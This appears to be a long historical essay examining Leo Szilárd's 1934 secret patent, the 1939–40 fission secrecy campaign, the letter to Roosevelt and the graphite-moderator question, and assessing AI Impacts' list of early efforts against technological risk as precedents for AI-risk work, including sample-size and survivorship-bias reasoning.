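For a solid ball in empty space, the equation gives a critical radius of πa√(f/3). If neutrons travelled 3 centimetres between collisions and f was 3, the critical radius would be about 9.4 centimetres. The reaction would grow by itself in a larger ball, but in a smaller one it would die away once the experimenter removed the neutron source. Szilárd noted that water or lead around the material would reduce the critical size by scattering escaping neutrons back, and that a layer of the material thicker than the critical value could produce an explosion.

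Szilárd did not know which materials would sustain a chain reaction. In one of his examples, carbon absorbs a dineutron, a hypothetical pair of neutrons bound together, and gives off a single neutron. Beryllium then absorbs that neutron and gives off another dineutron. On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein calculates that each round would release about 3.3 million electronvolts, around a hundredth of the energy from one fission. Each round would produce only one dineutron for the next, so the reaction could not grow, and dineutrons are not stable enough to rely on.

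Szilárd also hoped that beryllium might give off two ordinary neutrons for each one it absorbed. Such a reaction would grow, but it uses up energy. Wellerstein writes that Szilárd had no reason to think any element behaved as he needed. That is a little harsh for beryllium, because the draft cites a measurement of its mass that physicists seemed to accept at the time, and argues that if the figure was right, beryllium could break up and release energy. Wellerstein's calculation implies that the figure was wrong.

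Szilárd came closest to the truth in a patent claim he wrote in March 1934 and later removed. It described a chain reaction carried by ordinary neutrons in an element with enough surplus mass to release energy by breaking up, and it named uranium and thorium as examples. Uranium was a good choice, but Szilárd did not expect it to split. He chose it because it gives off alpha particles, which does not show that it will also give off neutrons.

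A commenter on the blog objected that the patent showed more genius and less crankery than Wellerstein saw, since Rutherford had suggested in 1920 that groups of neutrons might exist. Wellerstein replied that speculating about such particles was different from seeking a patent that depended on them. He concluded that the patent does not describe a bomb, or really a reactor. Szilárd had worked out some general conditions for an explosion, but an engineer could not have used them without a fuel.

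### The War Office and the Admiralty

An ordinary patent makes an invention public, so Grace asked Wellerstein how a patent could have helped keep one secret. He explained that under Section 30 of the Patents and Designs Act of 1907, an inventor could assign a weapons patent to the British Crown, which could then keep it secret. Szilárd made his first applications in March 1934. In late June he filed the application that became the secret patent. He added to it in early July and completed it in April 1935.

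The main text of the AI Impacts list mistakenly states that the War Office had accepted the patent by 1936. According to Grace's report, quoted in the footnote, the War Office turned Szilárd down, and he successfully offered the patent to the Admiralty in February 1936.

Letters from the time support the footnote. On 27 September 1935 Szilárd visited the War Office's research department at Woolwich and explained his ideas to its director of radiological research. On 8 October Coombes (1935), the War Office's director of artillery, wrote that the department was confirming its earlier decision and saw "no reason to keep the specification secret". The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the same date for the refusal and dates the Admiralty's acceptance to the following February. Perrin (1949), who handled patent matters at the Ministry of Supply, later reminded Szilárd that the Admiralty had requested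 the secrecy restrictions.

According to Grace's report, Szilárd approached the Admiralty with a supporting letter from the physicist F. A. Lindemann, director of Oxford's Clarendon Laboratory. Szilárd warned that his process could contribute to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", and that foreign powers might use them. Lindemann's support may have secured the Admiralty's agreement, but that agreement does not show that anyone there believed the warning. Wellerstein thought the authorities may just have been patient with a man who seemed "kind of a crank".

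### What Szilárd wanted from the patent

Wellerstein told Grace that Szilárd was trying to interest the British authorities. Technical and security experts would have to review a secret military patent, and Szilárd hoped they would pay for research into whether the idea worked. On this view, he never expected a patent to stop the Germans. He knew in 1934 that the Nazis were dangerous, but it was not yet obvious that they would start a world war.

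In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart interprets the patent as an attempt to control the idea by the only means then open to a scientist who wanted to restrict how others used his work. This reading fits with Szilárd's 1935 proposal to Lindemann for a secrecy agreement, under which physicists would share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

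Szilárd's letters from the time are closer to Weart's account. In his correspondence with the Cambridge physicist John Cockcroft (Cockcroft and Szilard, 1936), he described references to groups of neutrons as "either misleading or dangerous", and said he had taken care to keep patents containing them unpublished. He hoped scientists could use such patents to gain some influence over "a socially dangerous development". He wanted Rutherford, Chadwick, Fermi and others to decide what to do with his patents, and he would rather withdraw them than let physicists profit from them.

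The letters do not mention military funding. But Szilárd was writing to people who might have disliked the idea, since Weart reports that leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and suspected Szilárd of wanting money. He may have stressed the motives they would find easiest to accept.

The two aims are also hard to separate. To get the patent kept secret under Section 30, Szilárd had to persuade a government department that it mattered for defence, and officials who believed that might also have paid for experiments. MIRI's summary of Grace's report does not settle what his purpose was.

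### Whether the patent could have worked

MIRI's summary is firmer about the result. Szilárd may have meant to hide nuclear technology or to bring it to the military's attention, but the patent "did neither". The patent stayed secret until September 1949, but this protected very little, because it contained nothing that anyone could have used to build a weapon, and German chemists found the missing process without it. It also won Szilárd no research money. When British officials examined the patent in 1949, Perrin told Szilárd that it relied on isotopes for which there was still no evidence. The officials thought it would be legally invalid and was of no interest to the government.

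Even if officials had taken Szilárd seriously in 1935, he might not have found a chain reaction. He planned to fire neutrons at many materials and see whether any sustained one. Wellerstein thought this was not a terrible plan, but he doubted Szilárd's skill as an experimenter and said that Szilárd was starting at the wrong end of the periodic table, with iridium. Szilárd's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* describe work on indium, which is even further from uranium. Testing uranium would not have guaranteed success either. Fermi had bombarded it with neutrons by 1935 and seen that this produced something radioactive, but he and almost everyone else failed to realise that the nuclei were splitting.

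There is still a good case that money would have helped. Szilárd, unlike Fermi, was looking for extra neutrons, and he had already named uranium as a candidate in March 1934. When he tested it in March 1939, he borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium for his neutron source. He and Walter Zinn, who had already built a suitable detector, saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Weart cautions that few laboratories could have done such an experiment, even in 1939. But with funding for a search in 1935, Szilárd would probably have tested uranium sooner, and he might have detected the neutrons before anyone understood where they came from.

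An earlier discovery would not necessarily have made anyone safer. Britain would have had a head start before the war if the news had stayed there, but a leak would have given Germany several years of peace in which to work on a bomb. The research was therefore worth funding only if Szilárd could also get the secrecy he asked for, which most physicists at the time opposed.

Wellerstein thought the patent was useful mainly because it helped keep Szilárd interested in the subject, so that he quickly saw what fission meant. Even this benefit was nearly lost, because experiments in Rochester, New York, convinced Szilárd that indium would not work, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin. Szilárd heard the news in January and telegraphed the Admiralty on the 26th to cancel his withdrawal.

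Szilárd's five years of thought gave him only a short lead in the physics. While Szilárd was in bed with a fever for about a week, Fermi independently realised that fission might release neutrons and start a chain reaction. Szilárd was further ahead in thinking about what to do next, and he soon began the secrecy campaign that led to the letter to Roosevelt.

### The six features

AI Impacts called the patent a "reasonably good example" of an effort resembling work on AI risk. It applied most of the judgements below to the secrecy campaign and the letter too, because they addressed the same danger.

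| Feature | AI Impacts' judgement of the patent |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Fairly novel |
| Low scientific concern | Yes, other scientists were mostly uninterested for at least five years |
| Complex prediction | Yes, the physics was speculative and the route to a usable weapon was complicated |
| Specificity of solution | Mostly, though encouraging local research would have had wider uses |
| Low feedback | Yes, Szilárd probably expected the danger to appear abruptly |
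| Early action | Unclear, but quite plausibly fifteen years or more ahead |

Soddy and Parsons had taken the step from concentrated energy to a weapon long before Szilárd, which supports Sinick's view that this step was easy. The new and hard part of Szilárd's forecast was seeing how one nuclear reaction could set off the next, and Sinick gave him no credit for that.

The scientists' lack of concern was also more reasonable than it looks now. Weart notes that Britain's leading physicists thought the proposed chain reaction was unworkable, and that they were right about the mechanisms Szilárd was then considering. The first atomic bomb still exploded eleven years after he filed the patent. Some of these physicists had worried about atomic energy in general. Badash and colleagues report that Rutherford said in 1916 that he hoped nobody would learn to release it until people had learned to live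 in peace.

How specific the patent was to the risk of a bomb depends on what Szilárd wanted from it. A patent meant only to hide the idea would have been useless if no chain reaction was possible, but one meant to attract research money could have funded useful nuclear physics even if the bomb proved impossible. Szilárd got some feedback from his experiments on indium, which showed that one version of the idea was failing, but he had no way to learn whether the patent was making a dangerous bomb less likely.

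Early action is the most doubtful of the six, because Szilárd's letters to Cockcroft suggest that he may have expected the danger in less than fifteen years. In April 1936 he wrote that they should not entirely disregard the possibility of far-reaching developments in the near future. In May he wrote that if groups of neutrons existed, there was a remote possibility of an industrial revolution "in the not too distant future". These remarks were about industry, and he told Rutherford that he was not convinced any important application was imminent. But he had bombs in mind as well, since a letter he wrote just after hearing about fission, quoted in OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, recalls the "hopes and fears" he had felt about atomic energy and atomic bombs in 1934 and 1935.

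Szilárd seems to have thought that the danger might come quite soon if he was right about the physics and might never come if he was wrong. A rule based on whether he expected it to be more than fifteen years away does not suit a conditional forecast like that.

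## The 2015 Szilárd report: the secrecy campaign of 1939 and 1940

The discovery of fission gave Szilárd a real nuclear reaction to replace the speculative ones in his patent. Fission could sustain a chain reaction only if each uranium nucleus that split released enough neutrons to split, on average, at least one more.

The number of neutrons released per fission therefore determined what share of them a chain reaction could lose and still continue. With two neutrons per fission, the reaction would die out if it lost more than half of them. With three and a half, it could lose up to 71 per cent. The true figure is about 2.5, but nobody knew it at the start of 1939. It was hard to measure because experimenters had to distinguish a few new neutrons from the many they were firing at the uranium. Szilárd wanted to keep the figure from Germany.

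### The approach to Paris

Szilárd began with Fermi, who had fled Fascist Italy and reached New York about three weeks before the news of fission. Fermi's reply was "Nuts!" According to Weart, who drew on their letters and recollections, both men wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought caution meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which would probably never happen, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

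On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris he rightly suspected of working on fission. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would send a cable if the scientists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own fission research, but said nothing about secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

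Szilárd's and Fermi's groups at Columbia University had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilárd and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi hated the idea but accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to delay printing.

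When they learned of the French article, Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilárd replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, and that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to join them, because otherwise the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, who took his time deciding.

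Szilárd's friends used the delay to recruit others. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled a detailed plan to a friend on Joliot-Curie's team. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Cockcroft and another British physicist, Patrick Blackett, promised their support, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Szilárd's friends also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Denmark, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

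Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought industrial power was much closer than a bomb. They needed to publish first to raise money for that work. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented agreement, especially one proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany.

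An American news service made things worse by wrongly announcing that the Carnegie group had published the discovery in February. The group had actually seen a different and harmless kind of neutron emission. The French replied that Weisskopf's proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilárd explained the mistake in another cable, but Joliot-Curie answered that he wanted to publish now. Pegram then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia released its papers.

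### What the French article changed

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. MIRI's summary of Grace's report concludes that the article caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

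The timing supports this for Germany. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April, a week after the article, and says the war office started a project immediately afterwards. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cites Grace's report and thanks her for comments, so his account is not fully independent of hers.

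It is harder to say how much later the project would have started without the article. Weart thought Szilárd's plan had nearly succeeded. But Badash and colleagues found that in 1939 it was common knowledge that fission had brought a hugely destructive bomb closer. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes a newspaper headline from that spring about how a bit of uranium could wreck New York. According to Ord, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer, like Fermi, had thought of a chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission. Szilárd could have hidden only the number, and a German laboratory with a good neutron source might have measured it.

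On the other hand, an agreement would have needed to hold for only five months in Europe, because British and French scientists stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September. This modest delay could have pushed the German army's first decisions into wartime, when physicists would have had to compete with everyone else for money.

### The papers withheld in 1940

Joliot-Curie's refusal largely ended the international plan. MIRI's summary says it largely ended the effort as a whole, but Szilárd and his allies kept far more out of print the following year.

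The United States was still neutral, and its physicists went on publishing. Szilárd asked Lyman Briggs, who chaired a new government committee on uranium, for help with secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. The government would do nothing, though in April 1940 an admiral observing one of the committee's meetings suggested that the physicists might censor themselves.

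By then Szilárd had completed a long paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked the *Physical Review* to hold it. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a thesis already in proof. When he suggested keeping back Anderson and Fermi's measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram had changed his mind about secrecy and asked Fermi to comply. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilárd a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could itself undergo fission. Szilárd saw that chemists could separate this element, plutonium, from uranium far more easily than anyone could separate the two forms of uranium. He replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy, and Turner agreed to wait.

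Nobody had warned Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who in June published the discovery of neptunium, the intermediate step between uranium and plutonium. Other scientists protested, including some in Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just joined a division of the National Research Council, and he used that position to write to journal editors. Under his plan, editors sent fission papers to a committee of physicists, which released the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones to a few people. Within weeks the plan covered all American fission research. When Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium at the end of 1940, it sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, which did not print the details until after the war, according to a book review in Inference.

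Weisskopf's plan had also protected authors' priority, so that protection cannot explain why Breit succeeded. The war can explain much of his success. German troops were pursuing the defeated French army in June 1940, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit also held a recognised post and needed only the cooperation of American editors. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists an obvious danger and support from gatekeepers such as journals among the conditions that make such efforts more likely.

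### What German physicists lacked

Keeping a result secret slows a rival only if the rival does not already have it and would use it. By this test, several of the American secrets had little value.

| Result withheld in America | What the Germans had |
|---|---|
| Szilárd's reactor calculations, February 1940 | Werner Heisenberg reported to the army on reactors in December 1939 and February 1940 |
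| The absorption of neutrons by carbon, spring 1940 | Heisenberg had predicted almost the same value, but a measurement in January 1941 came out much higher |
| Turner's prediction of plutonium, May 1940 | German physicists worked it out by July 1940 |
| The discovery of plutonium, early 1941 | They looked for plutonium but had no neutron source strong enough to make it |

Ord thinks Turner's paper would probably have moved other countries towards plutonium bombs, but by his dates, publishing it would have given Germany the idea about two months before German physicists thought of it themselves. Szilárd also could not assume that foreign physicists would notice an important paper. The Soviets found McMillan and Abelson's article useful only three years after it appeared, after spies had told them about plutonium.

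The reactor paper may have been more valuable than it looks. In July 1939, Szilárd found that the best design was a lattice of uranium lumps spaced out inside a block of carbon. The Germans mostly used layers, which work less well, and didn't try a lattice until February 1945. If Szilárd's paper described the lattice, publishing it might have saved the Germans years.

### The graphite question

Most arguments for the campaign's importance depend on the potential use of carbon as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator because fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones are more likely to split uranium. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon that factories already made in bulk, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce.

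An atom's capture cross-section measures how readily it absorbs neutrons, and a lower figure means a better moderator. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured 3.0 millibarns for carbon. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured 7.5, and Bothe concluded that graphite would not work without enriched uranium. The Germans turned to heavy water, most of it from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart wrote that if Fermi's value had been published, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed". Ord also believes that keeping it secret probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water.

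Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and reached a different conclusion. Bothe had put a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite bricks from the Siemens company and measured L, the distance over which the neutrons died away. He then used this formula:

σ(capture) = 1 / (3 · N² · σ(scattering) · L²)

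N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, and σ(scattering) measures how readily carbon deflects neutrons. Bothe used the accepted scattering value of 4 barns, but the correct value was about 4.9. Because that value is in the denominator, his answer for the graphite was about a fifth too high, 9.2 millibarns instead of 7.7.

Pure carbon captures only about 3.2, so impurities caused most of the rest. Bothe tried to allow for them by burning the graphite and measuring the ash, which accounted for 1.7. The main cause was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million matter. Some of it escaped as vapour when the graphite burned, and scientists did not fully understand how until the 1950s. Fermi did the same experiment within two weeks of Bothe and was equally puzzled. Szilárd guessed that boron was escaping, but the manufacturer's physicist did not believe him.

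Fermi's secret figure was also unreliable. Park and colleagues think errors in his method almost certainly led him to 3.0, and when American physicists repeated the work in 1942 they got 4.9. Heisenberg had predicted 3.0 from theory in 1939, so Bothe already knew the number and had rejected it. Bothe would have found a Nobel laureate's measurement harder to dismiss, and might have looked again for boron. But Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron in Bothe's graphite by April 1941 without Fermi's help.

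Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly, but the German army did. In a February 1942 review, the army acknowledged the boron in the graphite but still rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. Siemens had made its best graphite from American petroleum coke, which Germany had stopped importing in January 1940. Steelmakers were also severely short of coke. The Siemens graphite had 6.6 parts per million of boron or its equivalent, compared with 3.4 in the worst American graphite that Fermi's team considered and 1.4 in the kind the team finally used.

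Even the Americans barely succeeded with graphite. They found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania, and in May 1942 a test pile made with it reached a multiplication factor of 0.995, just short of the 1 needed to sustain a chain reaction. They then needed the highest wartime priority to get 250 tons of slightly better graphite. Ord's description of acquiring graphite as relatively easy is hard to reconcile with these difficulties. However, a Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect he meant purification by stronger heating, which removes metals but not boron.

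Ord adds his own doubt in a footnote, noting that Soviet physicists published an accurate value for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and that the Germans do not seem to have noticed. A paper by Fermi would probably have attracted more attention.

Park and colleagues have the stronger case, because they checked Bothe's measurement against Hanle's, while Weart simply accepted that the Germans had made a mistake. But Park and colleagues cannot rule out that publishing Fermi's figure in mid-1940 would have started a German search for clean coke a year or two before the army gave up. Such a search would probably have failed, because imports were cut off and steelmakers were competing for coke.

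### How much the delay mattered

Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb. Ord puts the cost of the American programme at $1.83 billion and its peak workforce at about 125,000. The Germans would still have had to build large reactors, extract the plutonium and invent a way to detonate it, a step American scientists found exceptionally difficult. In February 1942 the German army concluded that uranium research would not decide the war and handed it to the education ministry. That decision probably slowed German work on a bomb far more than any withheld article did.

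Grace concluded, in MIRI's summary, that Szilárd's efforts "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation", but may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. "In expectation" means on average over the ways events could have gone. For example, if open publication had one chance in ten of bringing a German reactor forward by two years, and would otherwise have changed nothing, then secrecy delayed the reactor by about two and a half months on average, although the most likely delay was zero. In 1940, that average delay would have justified withholding a few papers. The graphite study, which appeared long after Grace's report, makes it more likely that Szilárd's efforts made little difference.

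The campaign had other unintended effects. Soviet physicists realised in 1940 that America must be working on a bomb when well-known physicists stopped appearing in the journals. Secrecy also kept Fermi's result from French and British physicists. The French physicists who had escaped to England were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them in treating carbon as an unlikely choice until the Americans corrected them.

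Wellerstein told Grace that the self-censorship campaign was the most important thing Szilárd did, because it led to lasting institutions of secrecy. Physicists' private restraint became review by journals, then civilian government secrecy, and by 1943 military secrecy. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary. Szilárd later opposed the army's strict rules against sharing information within the bomb project. According to OSTI, the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, drafted a letter in October 1942 calling Szilárd an "enemy alien" who should be interned for the rest of the war.

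### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilárd also tried to speed up research on his own side. In July 1939 he proposed building a reactor with perhaps 50 tons of graphite and 5 tons of uranium, for about $35,000. Columbia was reluctant to pay, and the army and navy refused. On 16 July he and Eugene Wigner drove to Albert Einstein's summer house on Long Island to ask for help. The visit led to a letter to President Roosevelt that warned of a German bomb and asked for support for uranium research. Alexander Sachs, an adviser to Roosevelt, delivered it on 11 October.

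Roosevelt set up the committee under Briggs, which met ten days later. The army's representative thought the émigrés wanted public money for private research, and told them that morale, not weapons, won wars. He then offered $6,000 for graphite, as TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first* recounts.

The letter therefore achieved its immediate aim, but MIRI's summary does not credit the committee with the later acceleration. Wellerstein explained why in his interview with Grace. The committee paid for experiments to find out whether reactors and bombs were feasible, and by about 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort. British scientists concluded that America could build one and sent a report, which Briggs did not pass on. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew over to find out what had happened and persuaded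 several senior Americans, including Vannevar Bush, who took control of the research and pushed it towards production in late 1942. Ord calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after that as in the three years before.

Wellerstein doubted that the bomb would have come any later if Einstein had never written, because the navy's research laboratory was already interested in fission and a similar committee would have appeared. He admitted that this was speculative, and that the committee may have kept useful scientists from other war work. Ord gives Szilárd more credit, saying he played the largest role in getting the American government involved. Both can be right, since Szilárd may have got the government involved without speeding up the bomb. The letter may even have delayed it, because it created the committee whose chairman did not pass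 the British report on to the people who needed it.

### Whether racing reduces the risk

An American bomb would reduce the danger of Hitler being the only leader with atomic bombs. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made this argument in the memorandum that started the British programme. They knew of no shelter that would protect people on a large scale, so they thought the best answer was to be able to threaten retaliation with a similar bomb. Ord considers this reasonable, given what the scientists knew. Germany had started early, and it spent more on its V-2 rockets than America did on the bomb.

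Racing made the danger worse if the danger was that anyone would build or use atomic bombs. Ord reports that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme, and thinks the race probably raised the chance of a German bomb. Suppose the race raised that chance from 10 to 12 per cent, but cut the chance of Germany alone having the bomb from 10 to 3 per cent. Someone who feared a German monopoly should then support the race, but someone who feared any nuclear war would have to weigh the smaller chance of a monopoly against the near certainty that at least one country would have the bomb.

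The United States built the bomb and used it on two Japanese cities. Germany did not build one. Ord puts the deaths in Hiroshima at 140,000 within five months. Soviet spies obtained the American designs, so the scientists' work also accelerated a Soviet bomb. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail, but he could not have known that in 1939.

Secrecy was easier to defend than racing on either view of the danger, because it slowed a rival without building anything. But Szilárd never treated the two as alternatives. He kept results from Germany while using them to help build the first reactor, and in January 1944 he urged Bush to speed up work on the bomb. He argued that the public would not understand the bomb's power or accept what peace would require unless somebody used it in the war.

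### Why the scientists could not steer the result

By 1945 Szilárd was trying to restrain the government he had helped to interest in the atomic bomb. In March he wrote a memorandum on the need for international control and got Einstein to introduce him to Roosevelt, who died before they could meet. A meeting with James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, went badly. In July Szilárd circulated a petition warning that by using the bomb America might open an era of devastation. Bohr got further with a plan to avoid an arms race by bringing in the Soviet Union as a partner. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill blocked it.

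Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis examined these failures in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* and concluded that people who want to affect decisions reliably must be the ones making them. Langosco (2022) spent a few hours with the study before writing a review, *Linkpost*. He was sympathetic to their conclusion but not fully convinced, and accepted the weaker claim that anyone seeking influence needs a good understanding of the institutions involved.

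The secrecy campaign fits the strong claim rather well. Physicists and editors controlled what appeared in the journals, so in 1940 they could stop publication without asking anybody. They did not control how the government used the bomb. Oliphant's case fits the claim badly, since he had no authority in America and still helped change its policy within months. Frisch and Peierls also helped change policy in Britain by writing a memorandum.

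These three succeeded in urging governments at war to build a weapon, whereas Bohr and Szilárd were asking for restraint. Scientists without power may be able to speed up something a government already partly wants, but be much less successful at slowing it down. This would explain the record at least as well as the rule that only decision-makers matter, though a handful of cases from one war cannot establish it.

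Ord concludes that the scientists saw the main issues early and had some notable successes, but without "obviously creating good effects overall". He thinks individuals mattered a great deal, and that some may have moved the date of the bomb by a year or more. His list of influential individuals includes Szilárd, Briggs and Truman. He warns that the list favours people whose actions happened to have large effects, so concerned scientists can't use it to estimate how much influence to expect.

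## The 2016 list and how its cases were chosen

Ord's warning about influential individuals also applies to efforts, because people mostly write about those that seem to have mattered. AI Impacts published its list on 16 August 2016 to judge from similar past efforts how likely present work on AI risk is to make a difference. At its last update, in October 2017, the list still covered only how well each effort matched the six features, not whether it had succeeded.

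### The four entries

AI Impacts listed the cases it had found that matched the six features "relatively well", and gave only two of them an overall rating.

| Effort | Date | How well AI Impacts thought it matched |
|---|---|---|
| Wells's novel *The World Set Free* | 1914 | "Moderately good example" |
| Szilárd's secret patent | 1934 | "Reasonably good example" |
| Szilárd's other secrecy efforts | 1939–1940 | No overall rating; better than the patent in being narrower, slightly worse in coming later |
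| The letter to Roosevelt | 1939 | No overall rating; only six years before the first bomb, and the research it encouraged had somewhat broader uses |

Wells published his novel eighteen years before Chadwick discovered the neutron. His imaginary bombs were small but, unlike real nuclear weapons, burned indefinitely, so old battlefields stayed uninhabitable. Most scientists did not accept that such weapons were coming, and AI Impacts guessed that Wells expected them only many decades later. The novel is the only entry that passes the fifteen-year test even by the actual dates, since the first nuclear weapons came 31 years after it.

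Wells's novel is also the entry that looks least like an attempt to reduce a risk. People write novels for their own sake, and AI Impacts could not tell whether Wells wanted to lessen the danger, comment on it or use it for some other political purpose. If he only wanted a good plot, the novel does not belong on the list. Even if he meant it as a warning, it is hard to say what would have counted as success, because a story about atomic war might frighten one government into restraint and give another the idea of building atomic weapons. The letter to Roosevelt had a definite purpose and reader, but Szilárd and Einstein wrote it when fission was already in the newspapers.

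Asilomar is not on the list. Grace had found that it involved neither early action nor low scientific concern, so its absence suggests that AI Impacts applied the features rather than just listing the cases she had already studied.

### Why four entries amount to about one case

All four entries concern nuclear weapons, and three of them cover efforts by Szilárd. AI Impacts reused most of its judgements of his patent for his other two efforts, and it referred readers to the patent entry for what scientists thought of Wells's idea. If Grace misjudged how speculative the physics seemed in 1934, all four entries are wrong.

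Statisticians have a way of measuring how much this matters. If n observations are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n, so more observations make the average more reliable. If every pair of observations has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an equally reliable average:

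effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, knowing how one case turned out doesn't help predict the others, so four cases count as four. When ρ is 1, they count as one. When ρ is 0.9, the effective sample size is 4/3.7, or about 1.1.

Nobody has measured ρ for these efforts, but 0.9 is plausible for questions whose answers depend on what the efforts shared, such as whether the physics would work or whether Germany would get a bomb. The correlation is lower for whether each effort achieved its immediate aim, since the patent attracted no research money but the letter led to a committee. Even at ρ = 0.5, the four entries count as only 1.6 cases, and they count as two at ρ = 1/3.

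Finding more nuclear examples would hardly help. At ρ = 0.9, a hundred of them would still count as only about 1.1 independent cases, while adding one unrelated case to the current four would nearly double the effective total.

Asilomar is the obvious candidate for that unrelated case, and it is largely, but not completely, independent of the nuclear story. Grace notes that when biologists began to worry about recombinant DNA, people still remembered scientists' role in creating the atomic bomb. That memory was one of several influences on the political mood of the time, which Baltimore connected with his own actions on biohazards. The bomb may therefore have contributed a little to both episodes that MIRI studied.

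### How the cases reached the researchers

When MIRI set out to check the success stories about Szilárd and Asilomar, nuclear technology and recombinant DNA were already a standard pair of examples. *AI out of control* (2009), a post on a blog about ethics and technology, said that serious collective thought about a technology's hazards had preceded the technology in only a "surprisingly small handful of cases". It gave two examples, nuclear technology and recombinant DNA, and called the first debatable. A search in 2013 for people who had acted on a forecast was likely to turn up the same names, because writers on the subject kept repeating them. Carl Shulman, commenting on *Can we know what to do about AI?*, had made much the same objection to the first list of cases.

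The wording of a request for more cases can add to the problem. At the end of her interview with Wellerstein, Grace asked whether he knew of anyone else who had predicted a problem many years in advance "and done anything useful about it". He had just told her about Vannevar Bush, who wanted international control of atomic weapons in place before any other country had them, with the United States giving up its own. Bush warned President Truman in September 1945 that the alternative was a secret arms race. Wellerstein thought Bush, Bohr and Szilárd were visionary about this, but the plan collapsed when relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Bush was looking only a few years ahead, so his effort would not have met the fifteen-year rule. But a historian who is asked for useful efforts has no reason to think of failed ones that looked further ahead.

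Wellerstein also suggested that a visionary might be "a crank who later turns out to be correct". If uranium had released fewer than one neutron per fission, Szilárd would have had the same evidence in 1934 and taken out the same patent, but almost nobody would now have heard of it. Even for famous people, writers choose which parts of their work to describe. Wellerstein said the patent looks visionary only if you filter out its wrong and confused parts, and that popular histories tend to do this.

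The researchers took some precautions. Grace's six features describe an effort but not its outcome, so in principle someone could score Szilárd's patent from documents written before 1939. MIRI also reported that the patent had failed and that the danger behind Asilomar had been unreal, although these were the cases it started with and an encouraging precedent would have helped its cause.

Including Asilomar was also a precaution, intended or not, against studying only warnings that came true. But people remember Asilomar because the conference went well. Grace writes that it became a well-known model for making science policy. It would be much harder to find a case in which biologists proposed a conference that never took place.

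### What forgetting does to a success rate

Suppose people have made 100 efforts of some kind and 10 succeeded. Historians remember 60 per cent of the successes (6) and 10 per cent of the failures (9). Judging from these 15 efforts, the success rate appears to be 40 per cent, when it was really 10 per cent.

In general, if s is the true success rate, a the share of successes that people remember and b the share of failures, then

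apparent success rate = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

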